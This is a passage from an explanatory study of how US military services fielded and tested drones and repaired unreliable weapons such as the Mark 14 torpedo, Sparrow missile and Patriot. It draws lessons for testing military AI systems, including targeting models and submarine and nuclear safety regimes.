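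The Air Force and the Army both had serious arguments about who should control drones, and each concluded that it should have more control itself. The Air Force argued that drones owned by a division would go home with the division and sit idle while other troops needed them. The Army argued that if the Air Force controlled the drones, a brigade commander under fire would have to put in a request and compete with everyone else.

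A council of the services' vice chiefs recommended the Air Force, but Gordon England, the deputy secretary of defense, rejected the bid in September and told the Pentagon's acquisition office to set up a task force instead. Government Executive's *Pentagon rejects Air Force bid to control UAV programs* (2007) reports that Senator Richard Shelby of Alabama, where the Army had its drone center, helped insert language in a spending bill to stop the Pentagon from taking tactical drone programs away from the Army.

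This is the clearest support in the drone case for the theory of interservice rivalry. By then both services wanted more drones. But their competition caused problems. General Ronald Keys, who led Air Combat Command, complained in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Struggle Over UAVs* (2007) that perhaps a thousand drones were in the war zones with incompatible control and data systems. The two services were also competing for the output of one manufacturer, General Atomics, and Keys suspected that the government was paying twice.

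### What Gates changed

Robert Gates, the secretary of defense, wanted more drones over Iraq and Afghanistan. In a speech on April 21, 2008, he told Air Force officers that getting the services to send them had been "like pulling teeth". He set up another task force and, according to *Gates Addresses ISR, UAV Difficulties* (2008), put the Pentagon's director of program analysis in charge of it. Three days after the speech, he said he had meant the bureaucracies of all the services, FlightGlobal reported. That June he removed the Air Force's civilian secretary and Moseley. He said the reason was the service's handling of nuclear weapons, though Grant also connects the dismissals with frustration over drones.

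Posen's theory explains this episode fairly well. A civilian overrode a service in wartime, and the number of drones rose quickly. But the Air Force had already doubled its continuous Predator patrols, from six in 2001 to 12 in 2007, and planned to reach 21 by 2010. Gates sped up an expansion that was under way, much as McNamara had done with Army helicopters. Gates recalled in his memoir that he was determined to keep the Air Force from getting control of all military drones, so in effect he used civilian authority to keep the rivalry between the services going.

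Horowitz's adoption-capacity theory explains the limits on what Gates could do. Gates's task force paid for many drones with war funding on top of the regular budget, so money was not the main constraint. Michael Donley, the new Air Force secretary, told Grant that the service lacked the bases and infrastructure to absorb drones any faster. It was also short of pilots, and many of those it had were assigned involuntarily. Grant reads this as strong support for the theory, although he gives more weight to sustained pressure from outside leaders.

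The Navy's carrier drone shows how civilian direction can fail when no other service competes. Turner recounts how the Navy spent five years reducing a stealthy strike drone to a surveillance aircraft and then to a tanker, despite 15 years of research and clear guidance from the secretary of defense and Congress. No other service could offer to fly strike aircraft from a carrier, so the Navy risked little by stalling. Naval aviators' attachment to their own jobs would also explain this outcome, and one case is not enough to tell the two causes apart.

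### Careers for people who fly from the ground

Until 2010 the Air Force borrowed its drone pilots from other aircraft. Then it created a separate career field, known as 18X, for officers who would fly only drones. GAO's *Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2019) gives the percentage of eligible majors whom each promotion board advanced to lieutenant colonel, and simple averages of those figures show a large change:

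| Promotion boards | Drone pilots | Bomber pilots | Fighter pilots | Transport and tanker pilots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006–12 | 54% | 79% | 82% | 73% |
| 2013–17 | 75% | 76% | 83% | 71% |

Air Force officials told GAO that the early promotion rates were low because commanders tended to send their less competitive pilots to drone squadrons. They credited most of the later improvement to the new career field, but the dates make this doubtful. Someone who joined the Air Force to fly drones in 2010 would have been far too junior to become a lieutenant colonel in 2013, the year the rate jumped from 56 to 76 percent. Experienced pilots who had converted to drones permanently may explain part of the rise, since they made up 40 percent of drone pilots by December 2013. Pressure from Congress may also have helped. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Survey of RPA Manning* reports that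 lawmakers demanded an explanation of the low rates and a plan to raise them. GAO's 2014 report *Air Force* found that the service had not analyzed what was holding drone pilots back, so the cause of the improvement remains uncertain.

The improvement stopped below the top ranks. In 2016 one of the five eligible drone pilots made colonel, compared with 32 of 51 fighter pilots. Five is a tiny sample, but the result fits the rest of the evidence. Officers need staff jobs to reach senior rank, and in 2018 the Air Force had 83 reserved for drone pilots and 330 for fighter pilots. By 2019 an officer from the 18X field had commanded a squadron.

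The Air Force used armed Predators in combat for about nine years before it created a career for the people flying them, and it created one because it was running out of pilots. Rosen would expect the opposite order, in which a promotion pathway produces the new way of fighting. He may still be right about the longer term, since officers who have flown only drones do not yet run the service and its main plans still center on crewed aircraft. But a service under enough pressure can use a new weapon on a large scale while treating its operators as second-class.

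### Flying first and fixing later

The military used the Predator in combat before it was reliable. *RQ-1A Predator Unmanned Aerial Vehicle (UAV) System* (1998), a report by the Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E), described the drone as "attritable", meaning cheap enough to lose, at less than $3.5 million per aircraft. After operational tests in October 2000, the office's director, Thomas Christie, acknowledged the drone's military value in 2001 but concluded that it was "not operationally effective or suitable". By then the military had lost about 20 Predators, most over enemy territory, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Little Predator That Could*. The news site AccessWDUN reported Christie's finding that many known flaws remained and that crews worked around them, for instance by flying only in perfect weather.

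Pentagon officials defended the program, as Aviation Week's *Predator 'not suitable,' says Pentagon tester; DOD officials defend program* reported, and the Air Force went on buying Predators, eventually 174 of them. Its crashes did become less frequent:

| Period | What the figure covers | Rate per 100,000 flight hours |
|---|---|---|
| Five years to fiscal 2005 | Predators lost | 14.2 |
| 2009 | Predator accidents | 7.5 |
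| Fiscal 2011 | Serious accidents, all Air Force drones | 3.8 |
| 2014 | Predator, Reaper and Global Hawk losses | 3.2 |

The 2009 figure comes from AVweb's *Accident Rates*, the 2011 figure from the U.S. Air Force's *Safety at center of growing RPA requirement*, and the last from the U.S. Air Force's *RPAs meet mission goals safe and on time*. The table exaggerates the Predator's improvement because the last two rows include newer drones with backup systems that the Predator lacked. For comparison, the Air Force lost 3.0 U-2 spy planes per 100,000 hours in the five years to fiscal 2005. Air Force Times' *Number of Air Force drone-related mishaps has remained steady since 2011* (2018) describes a similar pattern for all three drones, in which rates started high, fell sharply as crews gained practice, and then leveled off.

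One Predator wing commander told Air & Space Forces Magazine that it was unfair to call the mishap rate high, because his small fleet flew about ten times as many hours as a typical F-16 wing in combat. The heavy flying is a good explanation for the frequent reports of crashes, but it does not excuse the rate, which already accounts for hours flown. His better point was that the Predator's rate had fallen faster than the F-16's did when it was new.

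Wartime demand delayed assurance. Moseley said in 2007 that Predators had never taken part in readiness inspections or in Red Flag, the Air Force's main combat exercise, because commanders could never spare them. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *GAO Improve RPA Pilot Training* reports that in a sample of records from seven drone units in 2015, only 35 percent of pilots had completed the training for all their missions, which auditors linked to the pilot shortage. The Reaper, the Predator's larger successor, reached Afghanistan in September 2007, but the test office did not report on it until 2009. By law, the test office must report to Congress when a system goes to war before operational testing is complete (DOT&E 2010), but the report does not prevent the system from being deployed.

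In *MQ-9 Unmanned Aircraft System (UAS)*, DOT&E (2011) judged the Reaper suitable for service and effective as a "killer", able to hit targets. The tests had not assessed it as a "hunter", which has to find the targets, and DOT&E reported that further testing was going on without an up-to-date approved plan.

Demand for patrols later gave the Air Force a reason to care about crashes. Twelve continuous patrols add up to about 105,000 flight hours a year, not counting flights to and from the patrol area. At the early crash rate of 14.2 per 100,000 hours, the Air Force would lose about 15 Predators a year, compared with about eight at the 2009 rate. Replacing the seven aircraft saved would cost roughly $26 million to $35 million, by AVweb's range for the cost of a crash. They were worth more than that to commanders in 2007, when production was behind schedule and the Air Force wanted at least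 100 more. A service flying one patrol would have saved less than one aircraft a year and might reasonably have decided the effort wasn't worthwhile.

The Air Force also learned from flying what to fix. Its analysts credited the better record to improved pilot training and changes to the airframe, and Torch's *Remotely Piloted Aircraft* quotes a safety engineer who saw the same life cycle in the service's other aircraft. The Reaper had backup systems from the start. War supplied the flight hours and much of the money, but only after years of losses that were tolerable mainly because no pilot died in them. Jumper, by then the Air Force chief, said in 2005 that the service had to "get our arms around this thing", after drones had twice collided with other aircraft and put people in cockpits at risk.

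Air Force culture probably made the Predator less reliable. The Air Force had its pilots fly the drone with a stick and rudder (DOT&E 2003) and land it by hand. The Army had enlisted operators fly its near-identical aircraft, which used an automatic landing system. AVweb cites a 2007 study that attributed 80 percent of Predator crashes to human error. War on the Rocks treats the difference between the services as a clear case of culture determining how people use a machine.

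The improved mishap rate measures only part of what AI assurance would have to cover, because it counts damaged aircraft. In February 2010 a Predator crew in Afghanistan wrongly reported that a convoy carrying families was hostile, and American helicopters killed as many as 23 civilians. The drone worked properly, so the deaths did not add to its mishap rate.

### What rivalry and improvisation would do to AI testing

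As long as money goes to whoever fields a system, rivalry should lead the services to field AI early and test it later. They also compete with AutoWarCom, the command for unmanned forces that the Pentagon announced in September 2026. If a service holds a model back for three more months of trials, a rival's less-tested model may become the standard.

The services might also compete to run the tests. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Army Pushes Back* reports that in 2007 the Air Force sought control over other services' drones, arguing partly that this would bring "greater safety of flight". If Congress paid for AI test ranges and simulators and put one service in charge of them, several services would probably seek the role and claim they had long been committed to testing. Those not chosen would complain, with some justification, that outsiders did not understand their missions. The likely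 compromise is a joint committee without a veto, like the task force that England created. A service that won real authority could use it to delay its rivals' systems while passing its own, so the service that runs the tests should not also decide who gets to buy.

Rivals could still be useful critics. Army and Air Force generals readily told Congress and reporters what was wrong with each other's drone plans. If Army testers could run trials on an Air Force targeting model and publish the results inside the Pentagon, they would have a motive, which the Air Force's own testers lack, to find faults. They would also have a motive to exaggerate, so someone neutral would need to repeat the trials.

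Users in the field will probably learn an AI system's weaknesses before the test agencies do, as American submariners did with faulty torpedoes in the Second World War. A headquarters might keep an informal list of questions that its language model gets wrong. That would be assurance work, but the list would be lost when the staff rotated home unless the service collected such lists and used them in training. Workarounds can also delay repairs. Predator crews who waited for clear skies avoided some crashes, but also made it less urgent to fix the aircraft's problems in bad weather.

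Horowitz's theory suggests that AI will spread much faster than the means of checking it. A staff can start using a language model in an afternoon, at little cost and with hardly any reorganization. Checking it takes specialists, simulators and somebody with the authority to withdraw it, all of which an organization acquires slowly. If the theory is right, the Space Force, founded in 2019, should build checking into its routines more easily than the Army, provided it has enough people.

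Predators eventually became safer because each crash destroyed Air Force property, and the service already had an office that counted and investigated such losses. The same pressure should make AI that flies or steers vehicles safer, because its failures also leave wrecks. The pressure will be much weaker for AI that recommends targets, because a wrong recommendation may leave no trace in the service's records and the people it harms are usually outside the service. Wartime demand could therefore produce reliable autopilots while leaving targeting software nearly as unproven as when it was first used, unless someone makes the services count its mistakes too.

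## How services have dealt with unreliable weapons

When a Predator crashed, the Air Force could count the wreck, but many weapon failures leave less evidence. Through a periscope, a torpedo that runs under a ship looks much like one that the crew aimed badly. The service then has to find out for itself that its weapon doesn't work, and the people who know the weapon best are usually the ones who designed it.

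### The Mark 14 torpedo, 1941–43

American submarines entered World War II with the Mark 14, a torpedo that the Navy's Bureau of Ordnance designed, built and tested at its station in Newport, Rhode Island. It had three faults. It ran about ten feet deeper than its crew set it. Its magnetic exploder, meant to go off beneath a ship's keel, often went off early. Its contact exploder, meant to go off when the torpedo struck the hull, often failed. While the torpedoes ran too deep, nobody could tell that the exploders were also faulty. Once the depth was corrected, the early explosions hid many of the contact exploder's failures.

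Newport had checked running depth for years, but according to *Torpedoes*, a chapter of the Bureau's own wartime history, its recorder made the same error as the torpedo. Both calculated depth from water pressure measured at a point where it was misleading, so their readings agreed. Newport sometimes fired torpedoes through nets and got a different depth, but the testers believed the recorder. Practice torpedoes also carried a light head so they would float afterward, while the Bureau kept making the real warhead heavier. The magnetic exploder sank an old submarine in a 1926 test, and the Navy never fired another at a target ship to destroy it before the war. The Bureau kept the exploder so secret that the fleet did not know it existed until 1941.

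There was a warning in 1938, when half the torpedoes in a destroyer exercise off California malfunctioned and many surfaced with mud on their heads from hitting the bottom, 90 feet down. The Bureau's investigator gave more weight to signs of poor maintenance.

Others after him also blamed the crews. In January 1942, after complaints from the Pacific, the Bureau sent an expert to Pearl Harbor. *Mark XIV Torpedo Case Study* (Matthews, 2011) quotes an officer who recalled that the expert turned a torpedo's gyroscope backward during a drill, apparently to catch the crew out. The officer noticed and corrected it, but the expert's report still blamed the crews. *H-008-3* (Cox, 2017) recounts that some captains lost their commands for supposed incompetence or timidity.

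Rear Admiral Charles Lockwood, who took over the submarines in western Australia in 1942, believed his captains. On June 20, he began test-firing torpedoes at a moored fishing net, and the holes in the net showed that the torpedoes ran an average of 11 feet too deep. The Bureau of Ordnance replied that he had balanced the torpedoes wrongly. He repeated the test and got the same result. Admiral Ernest King, the head of the Navy, then confronted the Bureau, which admitted to a ten-foot error on August 1. Submarines had fired more than 800 torpedoes in combat before Lockwood's first test.

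The Navy took another year to deal with the exploders. Submariners thought about 10 percent of torpedoes exploded early, while the Bureau estimated no more than 2 percent. Admiral Chester Nimitz ordered the Pacific Fleet to switch off the magnetic exploder in the summer of 1943 (Cox gives June 24, and the Bureau's history July 24). Rear Admiral Ralph Christie, who had helped develop the exploder, kept his submarines in the Southwest Pacific using it until the following spring.

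In mid-1943 the submarine command at Pearl Harbor reported nine contact-exploder failures, against more than 600 hits. If these figures were right, about 1.5 percent of torpedoes that struck a ship were duds, and the chance of three duds in a row was about three in a million, assuming that each failed independently. In July the submarine *Tinosa* fired 15 torpedoes at a large Japanese tanker and claimed 12 hits, but only the first two salvos produced any explosions, and her captain took his last torpedo home unfired.

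Lockwood, by then at Pearl Harbor, had torpedoes fired into an underwater cliff and dummy warheads dropped onto steel plates. A square hit jammed the firing pin, while a glancing one often let it work, so the best shots were the most likely to fail. The *Tinosa*'s captain was aiming at a crippled ship and was probably hitting it squarely again and again. Lockwood's men made a lighter pin, and the Bureau added a stronger spring. Matthews counts 21 months from the attack on Pearl Harbor to the last repair.

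The Bureau had some excuse, because some captains reported hits with more than 60 percent of their torpedoes and others with less than 10 percent, which suggests human error. The submariners also spoiled the evidence. According to Cox, some switched off the magnetic exploder against orders, then exaggerated the size of their targets to justify using extra torpedoes. Admiral William Blandy, the Bureau's chief, still told Newport that it should have done the work years earlier, and ordered that no torpedo device become standard without tests as close as possible to battle conditions. But the fleet no longer trusted the magnetic exploder, and hardly anyone would try the improved versions.

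Adam Grissom's account of change that starts in the field fits this case best. Submariners found the faults and helped design the repair, while civilian leaders played little part. The submariners still needed an admiral to run the tests and the Navy's chief to make the Bureau listen.

### The Sparrow missile and the Ault report

American F-4 fighters over Vietnam carried the radar-guided Sparrow missile and the simpler, mostly heat-seeking Sidewinder. Between June 1965 and September 1968, Navy and Air Force pilots fired almost 600 air-to-air missiles and got about one kill for every ten attempts. War on the Rocks reports that they shot down two enemy aircraft for each one they lost, compared with ten in Korea.

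Those results were obvious, but their cause was unclear. The services had already run several reviews of parts of the problem, and some recommendations recurred. In July 1968 the chief of naval operations ordered Captain Frank Ault to examine the whole process. Five teams followed the missiles from the factory through the depots, carriers and cockpit to the repair shop. Naval Air Systems Command's *Report of the Air-to-Air Missile System Capability Review* (1969), usually called the Ault report, describes a "virtual jungle of problems" rather than a single decisive defect. A conference held for the review identified more than 200 problems.

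Some of the problems began with the contracts, which rewarded an acceptable missile over a very good one. The Navy had also cut back reliability studies to save money. A carrier that sent back a broken Sparrow guidance unit waited about nine months for a working one. Some squadrons deployed with aircraft that had never fired a missile. The designers had expected the missiles to be used against large bombers flying straight at high altitude, but pilots met small fighters turning hard near the ground. When experienced pilots practiced on an instrumented range, they took about half of their simulated shots from positions outside the missile's limits.

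Ault's team estimated how often each step in a Sparrow shot succeeded:

| Step | New missiles | Fleet firings in the US | Combat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft's missile control system and missile guidance both work | 72% | 37% | 34% |
| Missile motor fires | 98% | 87% | 75% |
| Crew fires correctly | 99% | 96% | 68% |
| Fuze works | 81% | 73% | 74% |
| Whole shot succeeds | 57% | 23% | 13% |

The last row is the product of the others, so the success rate in combat was 0.34 × 0.75 × 0.68 × 0.74, or about 13 percent. Most of the loss in performance between the factory and the fleet occurred before combat. If crews had made as few mistakes in combat as in practice, the success rate would have risen only to 18 percent, whereas the same crews would have reached 39 percent if the equipment had worked as well as it did when new.

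The report recommended freezing the missiles' designs so that engineers could concentrate on reliability, and firing a missile from every fighter at least once a year. It also called for practice ranges on both coasts and an advanced fighter weapons school at Miramar, California, which became Topgun.

When heavy air fighting resumed in 1972, the Navy's ratio of kills to losses rose to roughly 12 to one, by the usual count, while the Air Force's stayed near two to one. Admirers of Topgun credit its training. The U.S. Air Force's *Flashback air to air missile reliability problems during the air war* gives them some support, since it describes wartime improvements to missile design as modest and without significant effect on results. Skeptics answer that Navy crews relied mainly on the Sidewinder, which Ault's team had already found performed better, and that the Air Force fought farther inland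 under different conditions.

Ault's figures cannot show how much training helped, because they cover only shots that pilots took. Training also helps pilots get into position more often and makes them harder to shoot down. It probably explains a good part of the Navy's improvement, but comparing the two services cannot show how much, because they used different missiles in different places.

Ault worked for Naval Air Systems Command, which bought the missiles, so his review was not independent of the developer. It was candid anyway, perhaps because the Navy's top officer had ordered it and pilots were dying. Rosen's theory fits this case fairly well, since senior officers responded to a failure they could measure and gave air combat specialists their own school. He would probably call the result a reform rather than an innovation, though.

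### The Patriot in Iraq, 2003

The Army's Patriot batteries track targets by radar and fire interceptors at them. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, they engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, almost certainly successfully each time. They also shot down a British fighter and an American one, killing three people. Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths* reports that a Patriot system mistakenly tracked another American fighter, whose pilot bombed a radar in response.

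The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Secretary of Defense, found several failures behind the incidents. The equipment that identifies friendly aircraft by exchanging coded signals "performed very poorly". Patriot batteries had weak links to other radars, so a crew could have little outside help in judging what it saw. The batteries also ran largely automatically, and the Army had trained operators to trust the software. That design suits a heavy missile attack, when people may react too slowly. In Iraq, however, the Patriots engaged few missiles, while coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties, more than 4,500 for every missile engaged.

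Two shootdowns in 41,000 sorties is one in about 20,500. A test agency would have needed about 61,000 simulated sorties without a mistake to show with 95 percent confidence that the error rate was lower than that. Patriot's initial operational test could not have come close to reproducing the airspace those sorties flew in, because the Army had only one flight simulator and could test only one battery at a time.

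More trials might not have helped, though, because many training exercises had already exposed the identification problem. The board was "puzzled" that the problem had never attracted enough support for a proper fix. When the board finished work in June 2004, more than a year after the deaths, it was still urging the Pentagon to "find and fix" the fault. It also wanted new software, displays and training to give operators more control.

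Rivalry between services best explains this case, mainly the neglect of a shared identification system. The Army ran the Patriots, but they killed a US Navy pilot and two British airmen. A shared identification system does not win any service a new mission, so none had much reason to spend its own money on it. Posen would expect the services to leave this kind of problem unsolved until civilians stepped in, and the main public diagnosis did come from a civilian advisory board.

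### Why Congress created its own tester

By 1983 many defense experts had spent more than a decade asking for an independent office of operational testing. *Better Testing to Prevent Shoddy Weapons* (Asman, 1983), published by the conservative Heritage Foundation think tank, sets out their complaints. The services often tested weapons against easy targets, and they often lowered the standard when results were poor. The Pentagon's head of testing reported to the under secretary who was developing the weapons. A congressional aide said that the department designed its own tests and judged the results.

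Lawmakers also doubted what the Pentagon told them. GAO found that the data sheets the Pentagon sent to Congress left out test results and known weaknesses. GAO also warned that Pentagon officials under pressure to field a weapon were not giving test results enough weight.

In September 1983 Congress created the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation. Under the U.S. Code's *Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (1996), the director must be a civilian whom the president appoints and the Senate confirms. The president can dismiss the director but must tell both houses of Congress why. The director oversees field tests "under realistic combat conditions" and reports on them to the Secretary of Defense and to Congress. The Secretary may comment on those reports. The law also requires the director to answer requests from congressional committees, and provides for a professional staff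 and a separately stated budget.

The director cannot veto a weapon, so the Air Force could keep buying the Predator after a bad report. But the office can make it hard for officials to say later that they did not know about a weapon's problems.

Opponents of the 1983 law said that another layer of bureaucracy would slow weapons that were already late. Asman replied that the office would delay only weapons that didn't work, but weapons that work have to wait for their tests too. A better reply is that the Navy saved very little in the 1930s by not sinking a few old ships to test live torpedoes.

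In 1995 a House committee proposed abolishing the office to streamline the Pentagon. In a speech, *Operational Test and Evaluation*, Pryor (1995), a senator who had helped write the law, cited former defense secretary Dick Cheney's view that independent testing "saved more lives" in the 1991 Gulf War than perhaps any other initiative. Cheney's praise suggests support for the testing, but it doesn't include a count of lives saved. The office survived, though the Pentagon cut its staff sharply in 2025.

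Posen's theory explains the founding of the office better than rival theories do, since civilians imposed a change the services would not have made on their own. But the reformers talked at least as much about wasted money as about the Soviet threat. Avant's account also helps explain the founding, because Congress gave itself a source of information inside the president's department.

### When services repair their weapons

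| Weapon | How visible the failure was | Who paid for it | Who investigated | Time to repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mark 14 | Looked like bad aim | Submariners in the same service | The developer, then the fleet | 21 months |
| Sparrow | Poor results obvious, causes unclear | Aircrews in the same services | The buyer's own staff, on the Navy chief's orders | Three years to the full review; a new missile only after the war |
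| Patriot | Obvious after the shootdowns, and known from exercises | Mostly another service and an ally | An outside board | Identification fault still open after more than a year |

The Patriot shootdowns were the easiest failures to see and had the most independent investigators, yet the identification problem had gone unrepaired for years. The other two faults harmed the Navy's own people, and in both cases operational commanders kept pressing for a fix. Three cases can't prove much, and the Patriot crews' war was over in weeks, which removed some of the urgency. But the cases suggest that independence does more to help a service find a fault than to make it care about fixing it. Newport needed an outsider to test its torpedoes with a net, while the Army and the Pentagon already had exercise results showing the identification problem.

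Of these weapons, the Mark 14 most resembles AI that recommends targets. If a model picks the wrong building, its developer can plausibly blame old intelligence, a hurried analyst or a clever enemy, and point to good overall statistics. Lockwood answered that kind of argument by firing at a target whose position he knew. A headquarters could similarly test its model regularly on cases from the current war that analysts have already settled by other means. It could also preserve evidence, as the *Tinosa*'s captain did, by saving the exact version of the model and everything it received before a suspicious strike. Testers could then rerun the case hundreds of times, which is much easier than recovering an unexploded torpedo.

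Services testing AI would have to watch for Newport's mistake with the depth recorder. If one AI model grades another and both were trained on the same data, they may share an error, which the grading would then miss. Software faults are also often less regular than the fault in a torpedo that always runs ten feet too deep. A model might fail on one kind of roof or one phrasing of a question, so a commander could not simply correct for the error as submariners did.

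The harder difference is that the coalition knew its own aircraft were missing and who had been aboard, whereas the victims of a bad AI recommendation are usually outsiders. Unless the service sends investigators or takes outside reports of civilian deaths seriously, its figures on the model could look as good as the Navy's figures on duds did in mid-1943.

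## Safety rules that became part of service practice

Precautions are harder to sustain than efforts to fix a weapon that keeps failing, because the better a precaution works, the less reason people see for it. AI assurance would have to continue through long periods without visible failures. Two American safety regimes have faced that problem for decades, one to keep submarines from flooding and the other to keep nuclear weapons from exploding by accident.

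### The submarine safety program

On April 10, 1963, the nuclear submarine *Thresher* sank during a deep test dive about 200 miles off the northeastern coast of the United States, killing all 129 people aboard. Nobody knows the exact cause, but *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan* (2003) gave Congress the Navy's best reconstruction. The submarine had about 3,000 brazed pipe joints exposed to full sea pressure. During its last shipyard stay, inspectors checked 145 of them with ultrasound, then a new technique, on condition that the checks did not delay the ship. About 14 percent of those were substandard, which suggests that the whole submarine had more than 400 bad joints. At least one joint probably failed and flooded the engine room. Salt spray shorted out electrical equipment, the reactor shut down, and ice probably blocked the air pipes that should have emptied the ballast tanks.

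The Navy immediately limited how deep its submarines could dive. Within two months it had created a submarine safety program, SUBSAFE, and in December it issued the certification rules. The program is deliberately limited to providing "maximum reasonable assurance" that a submarine will stay watertight and can recover if it floods. It does not cover the submarine's ability to carry out its mission, and other programs deal with fire, weapons and the reactor. The strict rules apply only to the parts that matter for flooding and recovery, and diagrams mark the boundary around them. This makes the program easier to defend, because an engineer can look up whether a valve falls under the rules, and few officers would object to a rule that keeps it from leaking.

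Inside the boundary, the Navy requires "objective quality evidence" of each piece of work, which is a record signed by the worker, such as a weld form or a pressure-test result. Without it the Navy will not certify the submarine, "no matter who did the work or how well it was done". The Navy keeps these records for the life of the submarine. If a mechanic later opens a certified pipe, the people who authorize, perform and check the work must all sign for it.

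Three separate offices share control. The technical authority sets the standards and decides whether to allow exceptions. The program manager handles cost and schedule but has to follow those standards. The safety office audits everyone, including contractors and headquarters. Before sea trials, the program manager presents the evidence to the other two, and any of the three can stop the process until they have resolved a problem. A second review follows the trials.

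Every year, staff at Naval Sea Systems Command, which runs the program, watch a video about the *Thresher* and listen to a two-minute recording of a submarine's hull collapsing. Many of the designers and senior managers also go on the sea trials, so their own safety depends on the welds.

Between 1915 and 1963 the Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat, or one every three years. At that rate it would have lost about 13 more in the next 40 years, but it lost one, the *Scorpion*, which sank in May 1968 with 99 men aboard. The *Scorpion* did not have SUBSAFE certification, so the Navy can say that it has never lost a certified submarine. Sullivan says the evidence also points to a cause the program would not have prevented. That is the Navy's own judgment about a loss that people still argue over, and it leaves out that the Navy was still sending uncertified submarines to sea five years after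 the *Thresher*. Even if the *Scorpion* counts against the program, the improvement is large. Better submarines must explain some of it, since the earlier period goes back to the First World War.

The program also nearly faded. In 1984 the Navy ordered a full evaluation, and the next year it set up the safety office as an independent organization. Auditors found discrepancies, and several certified components failed. Senior engineers began a review, which became more urgent after the space shuttle *Challenger* broke up in January 1986. They found complacency "fostered by past success" and that people had begun to treat the standards as goals rather than requirements.

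No civilian ordered the Navy to create SUBSAFE, although a congressional committee held hearings on the *Thresher* that summer, and the admirals knew it was watching. People inside the Navy also noticed the decline in the 1980s. The specialty seems to have helped at least one officer's career. In 2003 Sullivan was the rear admiral responsible for the program's technical requirements, and he later became a vice admiral and commanded Naval Sea Systems Command. After he retired, he filled a hall with a talk on the subject (McKnight, 2019, *Former COMNAVSEA Sullivan Packs House at Carderock for Lecture on Submarine Safety*).

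### Always and never

Safety devices on nuclear weapons, unlike watertight pipes, face the objection that they might stop the weapon from working. Specialists call this the always/never problem. A nuclear weapon must always work when ordered and never otherwise, but each switch that prevents an accident is also another part that could fail in a war. In *One in a Million, Given the Accident*, Weaver describes how the Army used this argument in the late 1950s against a safety switch for missile warheads. Weaver is an engineer at Sandia, the national laboratory whose engineers proposed the switch.

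Early American nuclear bombs were fairly safe in a crash because crews kept the nuclear core separate until shortly before use. In the late 1950s designers began sealing the core inside, so preventing an accidental explosion depended on switches. In January 1961 a B-52 carrying two of the new bombs broke apart over Goldsboro, North Carolina. The breakup and fall damaged or activated three of the four safety mechanisms on one bomb, leaving a single low-voltage switch to prevent a nuclear explosion. Crews had made other flights with that kind of switch accidentally armed.

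Officials had trouble deciding how safe was safe enough. One early Pentagon study assumed that the public would tolerate accidental nuclear explosions about as often as major natural disasters. It recommended limiting the annual chance of an accidental explosion to one in 100,000 for hydrogen bombs and one in 125 for atomic bombs. At one in 125, an explosion becomes more likely than not within 87 years. By the 1960s, agencies were quoting probabilities without saying clearly whether they applied to one weapon or all of them, or to a year or a lifetime.

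Carl Walske, the defense secretary's assistant for atomic energy, settled the question in a letter of March 14, 1968, which Ullrich (2017), in *Turning Point*, reproduces. Until a bomb receives the signal that prepares it for use, the chance that faulty components will set off a nuclear explosion must not exceed:

- one in a billion over the bomb's lifetime, in normal conditions
- one in a million per accident, in abnormal conditions such as a crash or fire

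The letter defines abnormal conditions as those in which nobody expects the bomb to remain fully reliable. This removes much of the conflict between the requirements that a bomb always work when its use is ordered and never detonate otherwise. A bomb in a burning aircraft no longer has to work, so designers can make it become inoperable.

Testing alone could not prove that a bomb met the limit. Showing a risk below one in a million with 95 percent confidence would take almost three million staged accidents without an explosion, by the calculation used earlier for AI systems. In 1968 Sandia set up an independent safety department, whose engineers burned and crushed components to see what happened. Circuit boards melted and made new connections, and impacts forced switches closed. The engineers put the wreckage in a "burned board room" and showed it to visiting Pentagon officials.

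Their new design surrounds the detonation system with barriers. A "strong link" lets the arming signal through only if it matches a complex pattern that an accident is very unlikely to produce. A "weak link" is a vital part that fails at a lower temperature than the barriers do, so a fire disables the bomb before breaching them. If two safety systems each fail once in 1,000 accidents, both will fail once in a million, but only if their failures are independent. If one accident in 10,000 defeats both, the risk is about a hundred times the one-in-a-million limit.

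The armed forces adopted the design slowly because neither the Pentagon nor the laboratories wanted to pay for refitting old weapons. In 1990 only half the stockpile had it.

### Kennedy's locks

Feaver, in *Guarding the Guardians* (1992), treats always/never as a problem of civilian control. Political leaders can delegate, trusting officers to use nuclear weapons only as authorized. This favors "always", because a commander can still fire if an attack destroys Washington. Leaders can instead use assertive control, physically preventing officers from using the weapons without permission, which favors "never".

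President Kennedy chose assertive control for the weapons in Europe. According to the National Security Archive, he and his national security adviser stopped sending nuclear weapons to NATO allies until there were plans to put locks on them. On June 6, 1962, in *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160*, he ordered locks for all weapons assigned to NATO commands, including those that American forces held. Some weapons would get an electromechanical lock that needed a numerical code, and others would get a combination lock over the socket for the arming plug.

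Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, told him that the locks would stop a lone psychotic and deter troops from firing without orders in a crisis. They could not fully protect a seized weapon. Wiesner put the cost at about $23 million and did not think the locks would make the weapons less reliable. The Joint Chiefs had argued that no single device could improve both safety and readiness. The engineers renamed the locks from "prescribed action links" to "permissive action links", hoping to annoy the military less.

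Kennedy's order did not cover the missiles that Strategic Air Command (SAC), the Air Force's nuclear command, kept in the United States. His defense secretary, Robert McNamara, said he had personally made sure that those missiles, the Minutemen, got locks too. *How likely is a failure of nuclear deterrence* quotes Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer, who says SAC quietly set the locks to all zeros and everyone knew the combination. When Blair told McNamara decades later, McNamara said he was "shocked, absolutely shocked and outraged". The civilians had apparently never checked how the locks were set. The Air Force has denied Blair's account. If Blair is right, SAC obeyed the order to install the locks but defeated their purpose, because its officers cared more about being able to carry out a launch order than about preventing a launch without one.

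### Whether a clean record means safety

The United States has never had an accidental nuclear explosion. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan asked whether it had been careful or lucky. High-reliability theorists had found that organizations such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control do dangerous work with few accidents. Understanding Society's *High reliability organizations* (2019) lists the features they credit, including backup systems, constant training, a strong safety culture and learning from near misses. The sociologist Charles Perrow was more pessimistic, arguing that accidents are inevitable when the parts of a system interact in unexpected ways and trouble spreads quickly between them.

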